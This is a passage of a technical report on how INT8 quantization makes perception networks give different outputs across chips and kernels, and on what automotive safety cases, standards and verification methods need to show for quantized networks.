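A quantized network can give different results on two chips on the same board and matching results on chips on different boards. Shin concludes that only the kernel determines whether the results match. The evidence that chips with the same kernel match perfectly is weak, because only one pair shared a kernel. Shin also tested only one unit of each device and measured agreement on a classifier, not a detector.

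Most of these flips don't show up in accuracy figures. The Jetson's GPU scored 76.2% in INT8 and its processor 75.0%, but they disagreed on 39 images. These results cast doubt on Shin's description of the flips as neutral overall. If both scores come from the same 1,000 images, the GPU was right on 12 more of them, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in ten.

The perfect FP32 agreement covers only the chosen class, not the underlying scores. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) compares two kernels running the same small FP32 classifier on one processor. The outputs differed on all 1,000 images, but the chosen class was always the same.

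### Where two chips round differently

In the earlier example of one layer, the chip multiplied a 32-bit sum by 1/300 to get an 8-bit integer for the next layer. Suppose the sum is 1,950, so the product is 6.5. A chip that rounds halves away from zero outputs 7, and a chip that rounds halves to the nearest even number outputs 6. With the next layer's scale of 0.03, these integers represent 0.21 and 0.18.

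Exact halves are rare, but chips can also disagree on values close to a half, because they store the ratio with limited precision. If the sum is 1,951, a chip that divides by 300 gets 6.503 and outputs 7, while one that multiplies by 0.00333 gets 6.497 and outputs 6. Real kernels keep many more digits, so they disagree less often than this example suggests.

*The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) measured how often two kernels on the same GPU produce different outputs in language models. Both kernels received identical integers from every layer of two models. Their sums were exact, so only the rescaling could differ. For example, one kernel can multiply the sum by the two scales in turn, while another multiplies the scales together first. About five output values in a million differed, and never by more than one step of the 16-bit output format.

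Those tiny differences made the two versions choose a different next word or word fragment at 4.7% of positions, given the same preceding text. The rate was 34% in the tenth of positions where the two best candidates scored closest, and zero where the gap was large. Rescaling could plausibly explain flips at the rate Shin found, but Shin compared only the final outputs and did not trace the cause inside the kernels.

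### Two other possible causes

Some Intel processors do not always add integers exactly. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra point to an instruction that adds two products in a 16-bit register, which can hold at most 32,767. The sum 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, so the processor clips it to 32,767. Kernels that pair the products differently can get different totals. Newer processors with an extension called VNNI avoid this, but Shin's Core i9 lacks it.

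Software versions are another possible cause. The i.MX8M Nano ran ONNX Runtime 1.17.1, and the other processors ran 1.23.2 or 1.28.0. Shin argues that versions don't matter, because FP32 answers matched across all three versions and the two devices that agreed in INT8 ran different versions. But neither of those devices ran 1.17.1, so a change to the integer code after that version could explain the Nano's results. Only the comparison within the Jetson avoids both problems.

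Different kernels can also produce identical outputs, provided they add exactly and rescale by the same rule. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran INT8 versions of MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2 on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5. Timings suggest that the two processors used different instructions, but their outputs were identical for all 500 images run through each network. The researchers also compared every intermediate result for 50 of those images and found no difference.

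### Power-of-two scales

If every scale is a power of two, multiplying by it only moves the binary point and adds no rounding error. With such scales, the two GPU kernels in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) agreed at all 448 layers tested, up from 18 with the original scales. Chen requantized three language models this way, and the kernels produced identical text for all eight prompts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

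Shin tried the same remedy on the Raspberry Pi 5 and the Core i9, and it made the two devices' results differ more. Rounding each scale to the nearest power of two reduced the number of images on which they agreed from 958 to 919 and increased the gap between their raw class scores by a factor of 2.35. Rounding the scales up reduced agreement to 869 images and increased the gap by a factor of 4.34.

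According to Shin, the kernels don't treat multiplication by a power of two as the same exact shift, and the coarser steps enlarge their disagreements. This can't be the full explanation, because multiplying by a power of two is also exact in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Two kernels with equal sums should therefore differ only in how they round results exactly halfway between two integers. Shin tested whether such rounding caused the flips and rejected the idea, because the number of results near a halfway point barely changed and moved in the opposite direction to the number of flips.

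Some of the disagreement may therefore arise outside the rescaling step. Clipping of the 16-bit sums doesn't explain the disagreement well either. Rounding the scales up makes the integers smaller, which should make clipping rarer, but agreement fell furthest in that version. Comparing the two devices' sums layer by layer would show where they first diverge.

### Tools that discard or reject the scales

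Shin also submitted an externally quantized ResNet-50 to two vendors' accelerators. Qualcomm's tools compiled it for the Hexagon accelerator and ran it without an error message, but accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005 because the accelerator did not use the supplied scales. The same file reached an accuracy of 0.753 on an Intel processor. When Qualcomm's own tool quantized the network, accuracy on the Hexagon was 0.735, and the network ran in 748 microseconds instead of 1,052.

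DEEPX's compiler stopped with an error and produced no network. Its own quantization gave an accuracy of 0.766. An error message delays the engineers, but a silent failure could reach a car if they checked only that the network compiled and ran. A few dozen labelled images would expose a collapse to 0.005, but detecting a fault that lowered accuracy by two or three points would take a much larger test.

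Software can also silently run a different kernel from the one engineers requested. In one of Shin's tests, TensorRT was listed as available, but a library was missing, so the network ran on the ordinary processor and took 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41. ONNX Runtime accepted Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's request for a particular kernel library but used its default one. *LoopQ* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, describes a format with 4-bit weights and nominally 16-bit activations, which some kernels can quantize to 8 bits. Engineers therefore need to record which kernel ran as well as which one they selected.

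### Different quantizers, different accuracy

Using each vendor's own quantizer avoids these failures but makes accuracy depend on the vendor. In the earlier example, DETR lost 37% of its mAP with ONNX Runtime and none with DEEPX's tool, under nominally the same recipe. DEEPX's score comes from only 500 images, but the small sample can't explain so large a gap.

In *MQBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) simulated the quantizers of five software libraries at 4 bits. The table shows MobileNetV2's accuracy after quantization-aware training with two methods, LSQ and DSQ. Its floating-point accuracy was 72.6%.

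| Library and hardware | Weight scales | LSQ | DSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT, NVIDIA GPU | per channel | 66.1 | 48.4 |
| ACL, Huawei accelerator | per channel | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| TVM, ARM processor | one per layer, powers of two | 64.5 | 29.4 |
| SNPE, Qualcomm signal processor | one per layer | 66.3 | 41.3 |
| FBGEMM, x86 processor | per channel | 65.5 | 50.7 |

The choice of library changed accuracy by 3.6 points with LSQ and by 38.9 with DSQ. The accuracy of ResNet-50 trained with LSQ varied by only 0.6 points, so the choice of library matters most for networks that are hard to quantize. The results exclude differences between the chips' own arithmetic, because Li and colleagues simulated the quantizers in floating point. The libraries have also changed since 2021.

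In *Quant-Trim in Practice*, Dhahri and Urban (2025) tested networks on real but unnamed accelerators. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way reached 64.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 on one accelerator and 62.7% on another. The mean squared difference from the floating-point network's raw scores was 0.040 on the first and 0.021 on the second. Their method clips the largest weights during training and gradually introduces simulated rounding, so that one network suits several vendors' tools, and it reduced these differences to 0.013 and 0.016. Dhahri and Urban describe this as work in progress, and they did not check whether the two accelerators gave the same answer for each image.

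### Testing errors larger than the effect

A poor test can hide the effect of quantization or make it appear reversed. Shin compared a subset of 1,000 ImageNet images with the full validation set of 50,000. The subset overstated accuracy by an average of 9.77 points across eight configurations. It also reversed the sign of three quantization effects and changed 5 of 13 conclusions about statistical significance.

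The subset must have been easier than the full set, because the overstatement is too large to come from small sample size alone. At 75% accuracy, a random sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.4 points, so 9.77 points is about seven standard errors. For a car, the equivalent mistake would be to test on a few hundred frames from clear daytime drives.

Preparing the images differently can also change accuracy more than quantization does. When Shin changed how the software resized and cropped the images, accuracy changed by 1.07 points, compared with the 0.12 points lost to quantization. Engineers comparing two chips therefore need to give the network identical pixels on both. If each chip resizes the camera image with its own hardware, they should test that step separately.

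Running the original and quantized models on the same inputs makes small losses easier to detect. *LoopQ* compares their results on each task, using 1,000 to 2,000 simulated robot trials per configuration, and can therefore detect losses of one or two points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends reporting which individual answers changed and approving a quantized model only for the tools and hardware on which engineers tested it. Both works concern other kinds of models, but the advice applies equally well to vision networks.

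### Computers that check each other

Some vehicles have two computers that process the same scene, so that a disagreement between them can reveal a fault. Designers may choose different chips for them, because one defect is then less likely to affect both. If a driving network's outputs differed between the two chips on 4% of frames, the computers would disagree about once a second at 30 frames per second, even with no fault. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since a detector reports many objects per frame, while ResNet-50 chooses one class out of 1,000.

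Comparing two computers' outputs exactly works only if both use the same arithmetic. Shin notes that sharing a kernel defeats the purpose of choosing different hardware. The Raspberry Pi results suggest a compromise, in which two different processor designs add and rescale by the same rules. An exact comparison would then detect a fault in either processor, but not a mistake in the software they share. Running the networks in FP32 would not make exact comparison possible, because the scores could still differ.

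The alternative is to accept differences within a tolerance. Suppose one computer gives the distant pedestrian a confidence of 0.31 and the other 0.29. If each discards everything below 0.30 before they compare results, only the first computer reports the pedestrian. If they compare confidences before applying the threshold, the difference of 0.02 is within a tolerance of, say, 0.05. The driving software still needs a rule for objects that only one computer reports. It could keep them all, but that would cause more false alarms.

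Chen inserted errors into a kernel to test which faults a tolerance check can detect. The check allowed a difference of one step in the 16-bit output, the smallest tolerance that accepts normal variation between kernels. It missed four of the five kinds of rescaling error in every test, even when they affected every output value, because they never moved an output by more than one step. By contrast, giving the two kernels different inputs moved some outputs by up to 35,571 steps.

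In a car, a tolerance check should therefore catch gross faults, such as a wrong scale or an outdated camera image, but not slight rounding errors. Engineers could set the tolerance by running recorded drives through both computers and measuring how much their outputs normally differ. They would also need to insert faults to confirm that the check detects them. Chen's checks had originally passed two sound kernels, but that result did not show which faults the checks would miss.

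## What must a safety case show for a quantized network?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle system is acceptably safe. For a perception network, much of the evidence usually comes from training and testing in floating point. But the car runs the quantized version, which may miss different objects, so engineers have to show that it meets the safety requirements on the car's own chip. The published scopes of the main automotive standards don't mention quantization, so most conclusions about it are inferences from more general rules.

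### Faults, insufficient performance and AI errors

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, aims for "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour", as quoted in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022). Engineers give each hazard an integrity level from A to D, and level D requires the most rigorous development.

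The standard recommends many ways of checking software, but not all of them work on a neural network. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in the standard. It estimates that if nobody can interpret the software's inner workings, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of verification methods such as inspection do. These figures assume a complete specification, which doesn't exist for a task like recognizing a pedestrian. A quantized network is no easier to interpret than the original, so its safety case has to rely mainly on tests.

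ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system doesn't perform well enough. Rounding error mostly belongs here, because the converter and the chip can both work as designed while the confidence score for a distant pedestrian falls below the detection threshold.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI elements of road vehicles, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024). It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

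According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), developers designing an AI system must identify the differences between the development environment and the environment in which the system will run, and evaluate how these could affect the safety requirements. Training a network in FP32 and running it in the vehicle in INT8 is such a difference, although this reading is an inference.

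The table assigns four possible problems to the standards according to their scopes. This is also an inference.

| Problem | Standard that mainly applies |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changes a stored weight | ISO 26262 (hardware fault) |
| The compiler ignores the supplied scales | ISO 26262 (software tool fault) |
| Rounding lowers a pedestrian's confidence below the threshold | ISO 21448 (insufficient performance) |
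| The calibration set has no night scenes | ISO/PAS 8800 (insufficient data) |

Any of the four can cause a missed pedestrian, but each needs a different remedy. Correcting a tool fault won't help if the number format is too coarse for a layer.

### Confidence in the conversion software

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires engineers to assess whether a malfunction in a software tool could introduce an error into the vehicle's software or leave one undetected, and how likely they are to prevent or catch such an error. These two ratings give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. Level 1 applies if the tool can't affect safety or if engineers would very probably catch its errors, and it requires no further work. At levels 2 and 3, engineers have to qualify the tool, for example by validating it or by assessing how its supplier developed it.

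A quantizer can affect safety because it sets the scales and may also change the weights. A short test would reveal a silent collapse like the one Shin found but could miss a smaller fault, so the confidence level depends on how thoroughly engineers test the compiled network as well as on the tool.

Tool qualification can show that a converter follows its specification, but not that the quantized network is accurate enough. PointPillars, for example, lost most of its accuracy in INT8 with no known software fault. A safety case therefore needs evidence about the converter and separate evidence about the network it produces.

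The rules for tools apply to all the software in the chain, including the program that exports the network, the compiler, and the library that runs the network on the chip. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods. A quantizer that uses gradient descent to choose how to round each weight might be such a tool, though one that sets ranges from the smallest and largest values probably isn't.

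### What aviation guidance adds

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, explicitly names quantization in its concept paper on machine learning. The paper offers guidance on systems that assist or work with a human. It doesn't apply to cars, but it describes the conversion of a trained model step by step. EASA calls the network produced by training the "trained model" and the version that runs on the aircraft the "inference model".

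| Stage | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| After training | Document any optimization that may affect behaviour, such as quantization, and assess its effect |
| Before implementation | Set requirements for conversion, latency and memory, and a tolerance for differences between the two models' outputs |
| During conversion | Identify each transformation and the software and hardware it needs, and validate its effect |
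| After conversion | Verify that the required properties remain, and test accuracy, stability and behaviour in adverse conditions |
| Integration | Test against the requirements on the target platform, then with the sensors and other connected systems |

During implementation, EASA allows only optimizations that leave the model's behaviour and performance unchanged, within the agreed tolerance. If an optimization changes either, EASA wants developers to return to the learning stage and assess it there. EASA gives fixed-point arithmetic as an example of an allowable optimization, and quantization as an example of one that may affect behaviour.

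Which of the two applies probably depends on the tolerance. A 16-bit fixed-point network whose outputs barely change could stay in the implementation stage, while an 8-bit network that loses detections would have to go back. Developers need to set the tolerance before converting the network, because otherwise they could set it to match whatever difference the network produced.

Developers also have to assess differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the inference model. They can skip this if they verify all the model's properties on the target platform. Verifying on the target platform seems the better choice for cars, since the same quantized network can produce different outputs on two chips.

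EASA also addresses bought models. A buyer who converts the model has to meet all the implementation objectives. If the seller has already converted the model and verified it on a target platform, the buyer still has to verify the inference model. A carmaker would be wise to do the same, because Frank and Ardis showed that someone can train a network to work well in full precision and fail after quantization.

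### UN vehicle rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its vehicles on the road. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

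GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the global technical regulation, which requires a safety case and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the companion UN Regulation, under which authorities approve vehicles. Neither summary mentions quantization or the conversion of a trained network.

The UN Regulation seems likely to take effect in January 2027, the date given in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Global Issues expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still describes how countries can opt out before the Regulation enters into force.

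The rules also leave manufacturers to justify their own limits on accuracy loss. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relies on a safety case instead of a single performance metric. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes a framework for the whole driving system. The safety case presumably has to cover the quantized network, since the network is part of that system.

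A separate UN working group is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the risks in the May 2026 draft include insufficient test coverage and a shift in the data, but not conversion. The UK has proposed adding poor change management and supply-chain risks. Calibration images and conversion software would fit naturally under those additions.

### From the requirement to the vehicle

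Hawkins's worked example, a network that detects stop signs, can show how the argument might be structured. Hawkins does not discuss quantization, so this report adds the conversion steps and accuracy figures below.

Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Hawkins uses this limit and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement that the network correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one. Hawkins then translates these requirements into an mAP of at least 0.90. The network must also reach this mAP in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. All of these requirements stay the same when the network is quantized.

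The developers test the trained floating-point network on images that people outside the development team collected. Suppose it detects the traffic signs in 97% of frames. This result shows that the training worked and gives a baseline against which to compare the quantized network.

After converting the network, the developers run the original and quantized versions on the same images and record every sign that only one of them detects. mAP can stay at 0.90 while lower confidences reduce the share of frames with a detection to 94%, so the developers also have to check the 95% requirement directly, at the confidence threshold the car will use.

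Even a 95% per-frame detection rate can hide a serious failure. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs, each visible in 100 frames. If the network detects 19 of them in every frame and never detects the other, its detection rate is 95%, but the car may drive through a junction without stopping. Developers should therefore also count how many signs the quantized network misses in every frame.

The developers repeat the tests on the car's chip, with the final compiler and kernels. If the chip's outputs exactly match those of the simulated quantized network for every test image, the accuracy measured in simulation also holds for the chip on those images. Otherwise, the developers need to measure accuracy again on the chip. They also have to measure latency there, since simulation doesn't show how fast the network will run.

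**Vehicle.** Finally, engineers test the network with the real camera, image processing, tracking and braking. Detecting a traffic sign too late is a failure at this stage, even if the detection counts as correct in the image tests.

The table shows how far each kind of evidence remains useful.

| Evidence | Value after quantization |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements and operating conditions | Unchanged |
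| Records of data collection and labelling | Unchanged for the data they describe |
| Floating-point accuracy and robustness tests | Baseline for comparison |
| Tests of a simulated quantized network | Valid for the chip only where outputs match |
| Tests on the target chip | Valid until the weights, scales, compiler or kernels change |
| Vehicle tests | Valid for the tested combination of software and hardware |

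Robustness tests also need to be repeated on the quantized network. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Rounding could lower that limit even if tests on clean images show little loss, as in the experiments by Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues. The tests should also give separate results for each type of road user.

### Is PTQ or QAT easier to defend?

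After post-training quantization (PTQ), an assessor can still trace the original weights to their training data and settings. But the car runs a quantized version that was not itself trained, and what it detects depends partly on the calibration images and the converter. The developers have to control both as carefully as other safety-relevant data and software.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) exposes the network to simulated rounding, so training is closer to how the network runs in the car. It also produces new weights, so the developers have to show again that the training process is reproducible and that it hasn't made the network worse at detecting rare objects. The simulation can still differ from the chip, for example in how it rounds values halfway between two integers or combines layers.

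EASA's objective on documenting quantization applies only to optimizations made after training. Rounding simulated during QAT would therefore fall under its objectives for the training process. The final conversion to integers would still count as a post-training transformation, so QAT doesn't remove the need to check the converter.

| | PTQ | QAT |
|---|---|---|
| Original training record | Describes the network before conversion | Describes the starting point for further training |
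| Additional items to control | Calibration images, converter settings | Further training data, code, settings and random seeds, as well as the converter |
| Particular risk | A poor range, or rounding that suits only the calibration images | Changed behaviour after training, or a simulation that differs from the chip |
| Tests on the target chip | Needed | Needed |

Neither PTQ nor QAT is inherently safer. PTQ kept the training record of PointPillars intact, but the INT8 version was almost useless as a detector, and QAT recovered most of the lost accuracy. For CenterPoint, careful PTQ was as accurate as QAT and left the original training unchanged. With PTQ, developers can compare the quantized network with the original floating-point network to check whether quantization caused a missed object. With QAT, a difference from the original may come from rounding or from the extra training, so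 developers should also keep a floating-point network that had the same extra training without simulated rounding.

### A software update under each method

Suppose cars sometimes miss stop signs partly covered by snow, so the developers collect and label new images. They then retrain the floating-point network, convert it and test it on the chip. Before conversion, PTQ requires calibration, while QAT requires repeating the training with simulated rounding. QAT takes more work, but both methods produce new weights, so the developers must revisit the training evidence in the safety case.

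According to a UN document summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained network counts as a new version of the system. The manufacturer must validate, verify and assess it again, and deliver it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156.

Suppose the floating-point network detects the snowy signs and only the quantized one misses them. With PTQ, the developers might fix this by choosing better activation ranges, which is not retraining and may leave all the weights unchanged. But a new range changes how the network processes every image, so a change made for snow could cause missed signs in sunshine. The reasons for testing a retrained network therefore apply here too, even if the rule mentions only retraining.

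A compiler update can shift the advantage from PTQ to QAT. With PTQ, the new compiler may choose different scales from the same calibration images, so the developers have a different network to assess. A QAT network usually comes with its own scales. If the new compiler uses them and the outputs on the chip match those from the old version, the developers can reuse much of the earlier evidence. But if the new compiler rounds values or combines layers differently, they may have to retrain the network.

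| Change | Work with PTQ | Work with QAT |
|---|---|---|
| New training images | Retrain, calibrate, convert, test | Retrain with simulated rounding, convert, test |
| Better activation ranges | Calibrate, convert, test | Adjust the scales, usually train briefly, convert, test |
| New compiler | Convert with the archived images or scales, test | Compile with the stored scales, test |

In each case, the developers should run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine the signs that only the old one detected. PTQ can shorten the time needed to build an update, but not the time needed to test it on the chip.

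### Why a benchmark's tolerance is not a safety limit

MLPerf Automotive sets minimum accuracy at 99.9% of the reference for SSD and DeepLabv3+ and 99% for BEVFormer and UniAD. Carmakers and suppliers use the benchmark to compare chips. The limits are meant to stop a supplier from gaining speed by sacrificing too much accuracy, not to support a safety case, though they look strict enough for one.

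Shojaei and colleagues describe the tolerances as a balance between safety requirements and what is feasible, but they based the numbers on what quantized versions of these networks had achieved in public results and in their own tests. The danger of missing an object would not explain why they allow BEVFormer ten times the relative loss of SSD.

The ban on QAT in the benchmark's closed division, where suppliers compete under equal conditions, is also no evidence that PTQ is safer. Shojaei and colleagues exclude QAT because the benchmark measures how well chips run a network, not how well companies train one. The open division allows retraining.

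The reference accuracy isn't a safety requirement either. Shojaei and colleagues stopped improving SSD at an mAP of 0.7141 because a speed benchmark needs only a representative network. A chip that keeps 99.9% of this accuracy also keeps nearly all of the network's original errors. A better detector could still be safer after losing 2% of its accuracy.

The limits also apply to averages, which can hide a large loss in one class, as in the earlier motorcycle example. If BEVFormer-Tiny, which scores 25.2 mAP, lost 7 points on pedestrians and gained half a point on each of the other nine classes, it would still keep 99% of its score. Shojaei and colleagues plan to add measures for difficult and rare objects, and for errors that cluster in time.

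### How much loss is acceptable?

A safety limit on accuracy loss has to start from the network's performance requirement. In the stop-sign example, the floating-point network detected signs in 97% of frames and the requirement was 95%, so quantization can lower the detection rate by at most two percentage points. In practice the allowed loss is smaller, because the developers also have to show that the result isn't due to a lucky choice of test images.

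The table shows roughly how many independent frames the developers would need to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%. Frames from the same approach to a sign are not independent, so each frame should come from a different approach.

| Measured detection rate | Independent frames needed |
|---|---|
| 97% | 200 |
| 96% | 1,000 |
| 95.2% | 31,000 |

A loss of 1.8 points would still leave the network above the requirement, but proving this would take about 150 times as many frames. Keeping a sensitive layer in FP16 may therefore take less work than collecting enough evidence for a network that barely meets the requirement.

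The developers could also set a limit on how often the quantized network misses a sign that the original detected. If they test 3,000 independent approaches and find no such miss, they can be 95% confident that quantization causes one in fewer than one approach in 1,000. Whether that is low enough depends on how many signs the car passes and whether a map or another sensor would still make it stop.

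The limit should also account for speed. Quantization may lower accuracy on single frames but produce results sooner, as the streaming tests of QD-BEV showed. An engineer could defend a small loss on that basis if vehicle tests show that the car reacts to hazards earlier, but faster results do not make up for objects the network never detects.

### What proof can add

Tests check a network only on the images chosen for them, while formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input within a defined range. Engineers can try to prove that a quantized network's outputs stay close to those of the original network, or that the quantized network itself meets a requirement.

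QEBVerif, a method that Zhang, Song and Sun published in 2023, calculates layer by layer how large the difference between the original and quantized networks can become. If the resulting limit is too loose to show whether the difference is acceptably small, the method translates the problem into equations and inequalities, some with whole-number variables, and passes them to a solver.

The earlier example of channel B can show how the first step works. Its weights were 0.12, 0.04 and −0.03, and rounding changed them by −0.02, −0.04 and +0.03. If each input can be anywhere from 0 to 3, the rounding error in the output lies between

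−0.02 × 3 − 0.04 × 3 = −0.18 and +0.03 × 3 = +0.09

Analysing the two versions separately would give a much weaker bound on their difference, because it would not account for both receiving the same inputs. The original output lies between −0.09 and 0.48 and the rounded one between 0 and 0.30, so these ranges alone would allow a difference anywhere from −0.48 to +0.39.

An error bound is useful if it is smaller than the margin of the decision. The distant pedestrian had a raw score of −0.80, and the confidence threshold of 0.30 corresponds to −0.85, so engineers would have to prove that quantization lowers the score by less than 0.05. The proof fails because the final layer multiplies channel B by 0.8, which makes the bound for this channel alone 0.14. For a classifier that picks the highest score, the gap between the top two classes must be more than twice the error bound on each score,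 because one score can fall while the other rises.

QVIP, a 2022 method, verifies the quantized network directly. It expresses the network's integer arithmetic as linear constraints and uses a solver to check whether any allowed change to the input can alter the output. If the solver proves that none can, the result holds for the quantized network even if that network differs from the original. The proof applies only to the arithmetic in the constraints, so the chip must round in the same way.

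Requiring the outputs of the original and compressed networks to be close for every possible input can be too strict. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead calculates a lower limit on the probability that they differ by no more than a chosen amount. It uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how much the error varies. An earlier method used Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the error's possible range.

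In one example, the older method guarantees a probability of at least 0.139 and the new one at least 0.236. An exact calculation from the same error bounds, possible because the example is simple, gives at least 0.778. The new guarantee is better but still far below what those bounds support, so a method like this could reject a network that is close enough to the original.

Li and colleagues start from one image and assume random changes to some of its pixels. A guarantee of 99.99% means that the two networks agree closely for at least that share of the changed images. Real scenes differ from one another in other ways, so the guarantee doesn't mean that the networks agree in 99.99% of traffic situations.

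The table compares a single layer of an automotive network with the networks that Li and colleagues tested. The last row is the earlier example of a layer with 64 channels at half the resolution of an 8-megapixel camera.

| Network | Input values | Values computed in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 784 | up to 4,096 |
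| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 3,072 | 10,240 |
| One layer of an automotive camera network | 25 million | 133 million |

These proof methods are further from automotive use than the number of weights suggests. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in the image, and a proof has to follow the values at all those positions. The CIFAR-10 network has about 23 million weights, more than SSD's 14 million, but one automotive layer has about 13,000 times as many values as the whole CIFAR-10 network.

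The CIFAR-10 tests are also further from driving because they used pruning, which removes parts of a network, instead of quantization, and changed only 30 of the 1,024 pixels in an image. Fog or glare can change every pixel. All the image networks were fully connected, and Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work. QEBVerif and QVIP were also demonstrated on small networks, so none of the three methods can yet verify a complete automotive detector.

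EASA expects that developers will need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that conversion has preserved a model's properties, but it acknowledges that formal methods for robustness currently seem limited to local evaluations. For a large camera network, developers would have to combine proofs about small parts with tests of the whole.

The rescaling step is a promising place to start because a computer can test it exhaustively. In the earlier 3×3 convolution over 256 channels, the sum of the products always lies between about −37 million and +37 million, which gives about 74 million cases for each scale and bias. Engineers could run every possible sum, with the bias added, through both the simulated rescaling and the chip's own routine, and check that the results match. If they do, and the chip also adds the products exactly, this would prove that the layer's integer output is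 the same in simulation and in the car.
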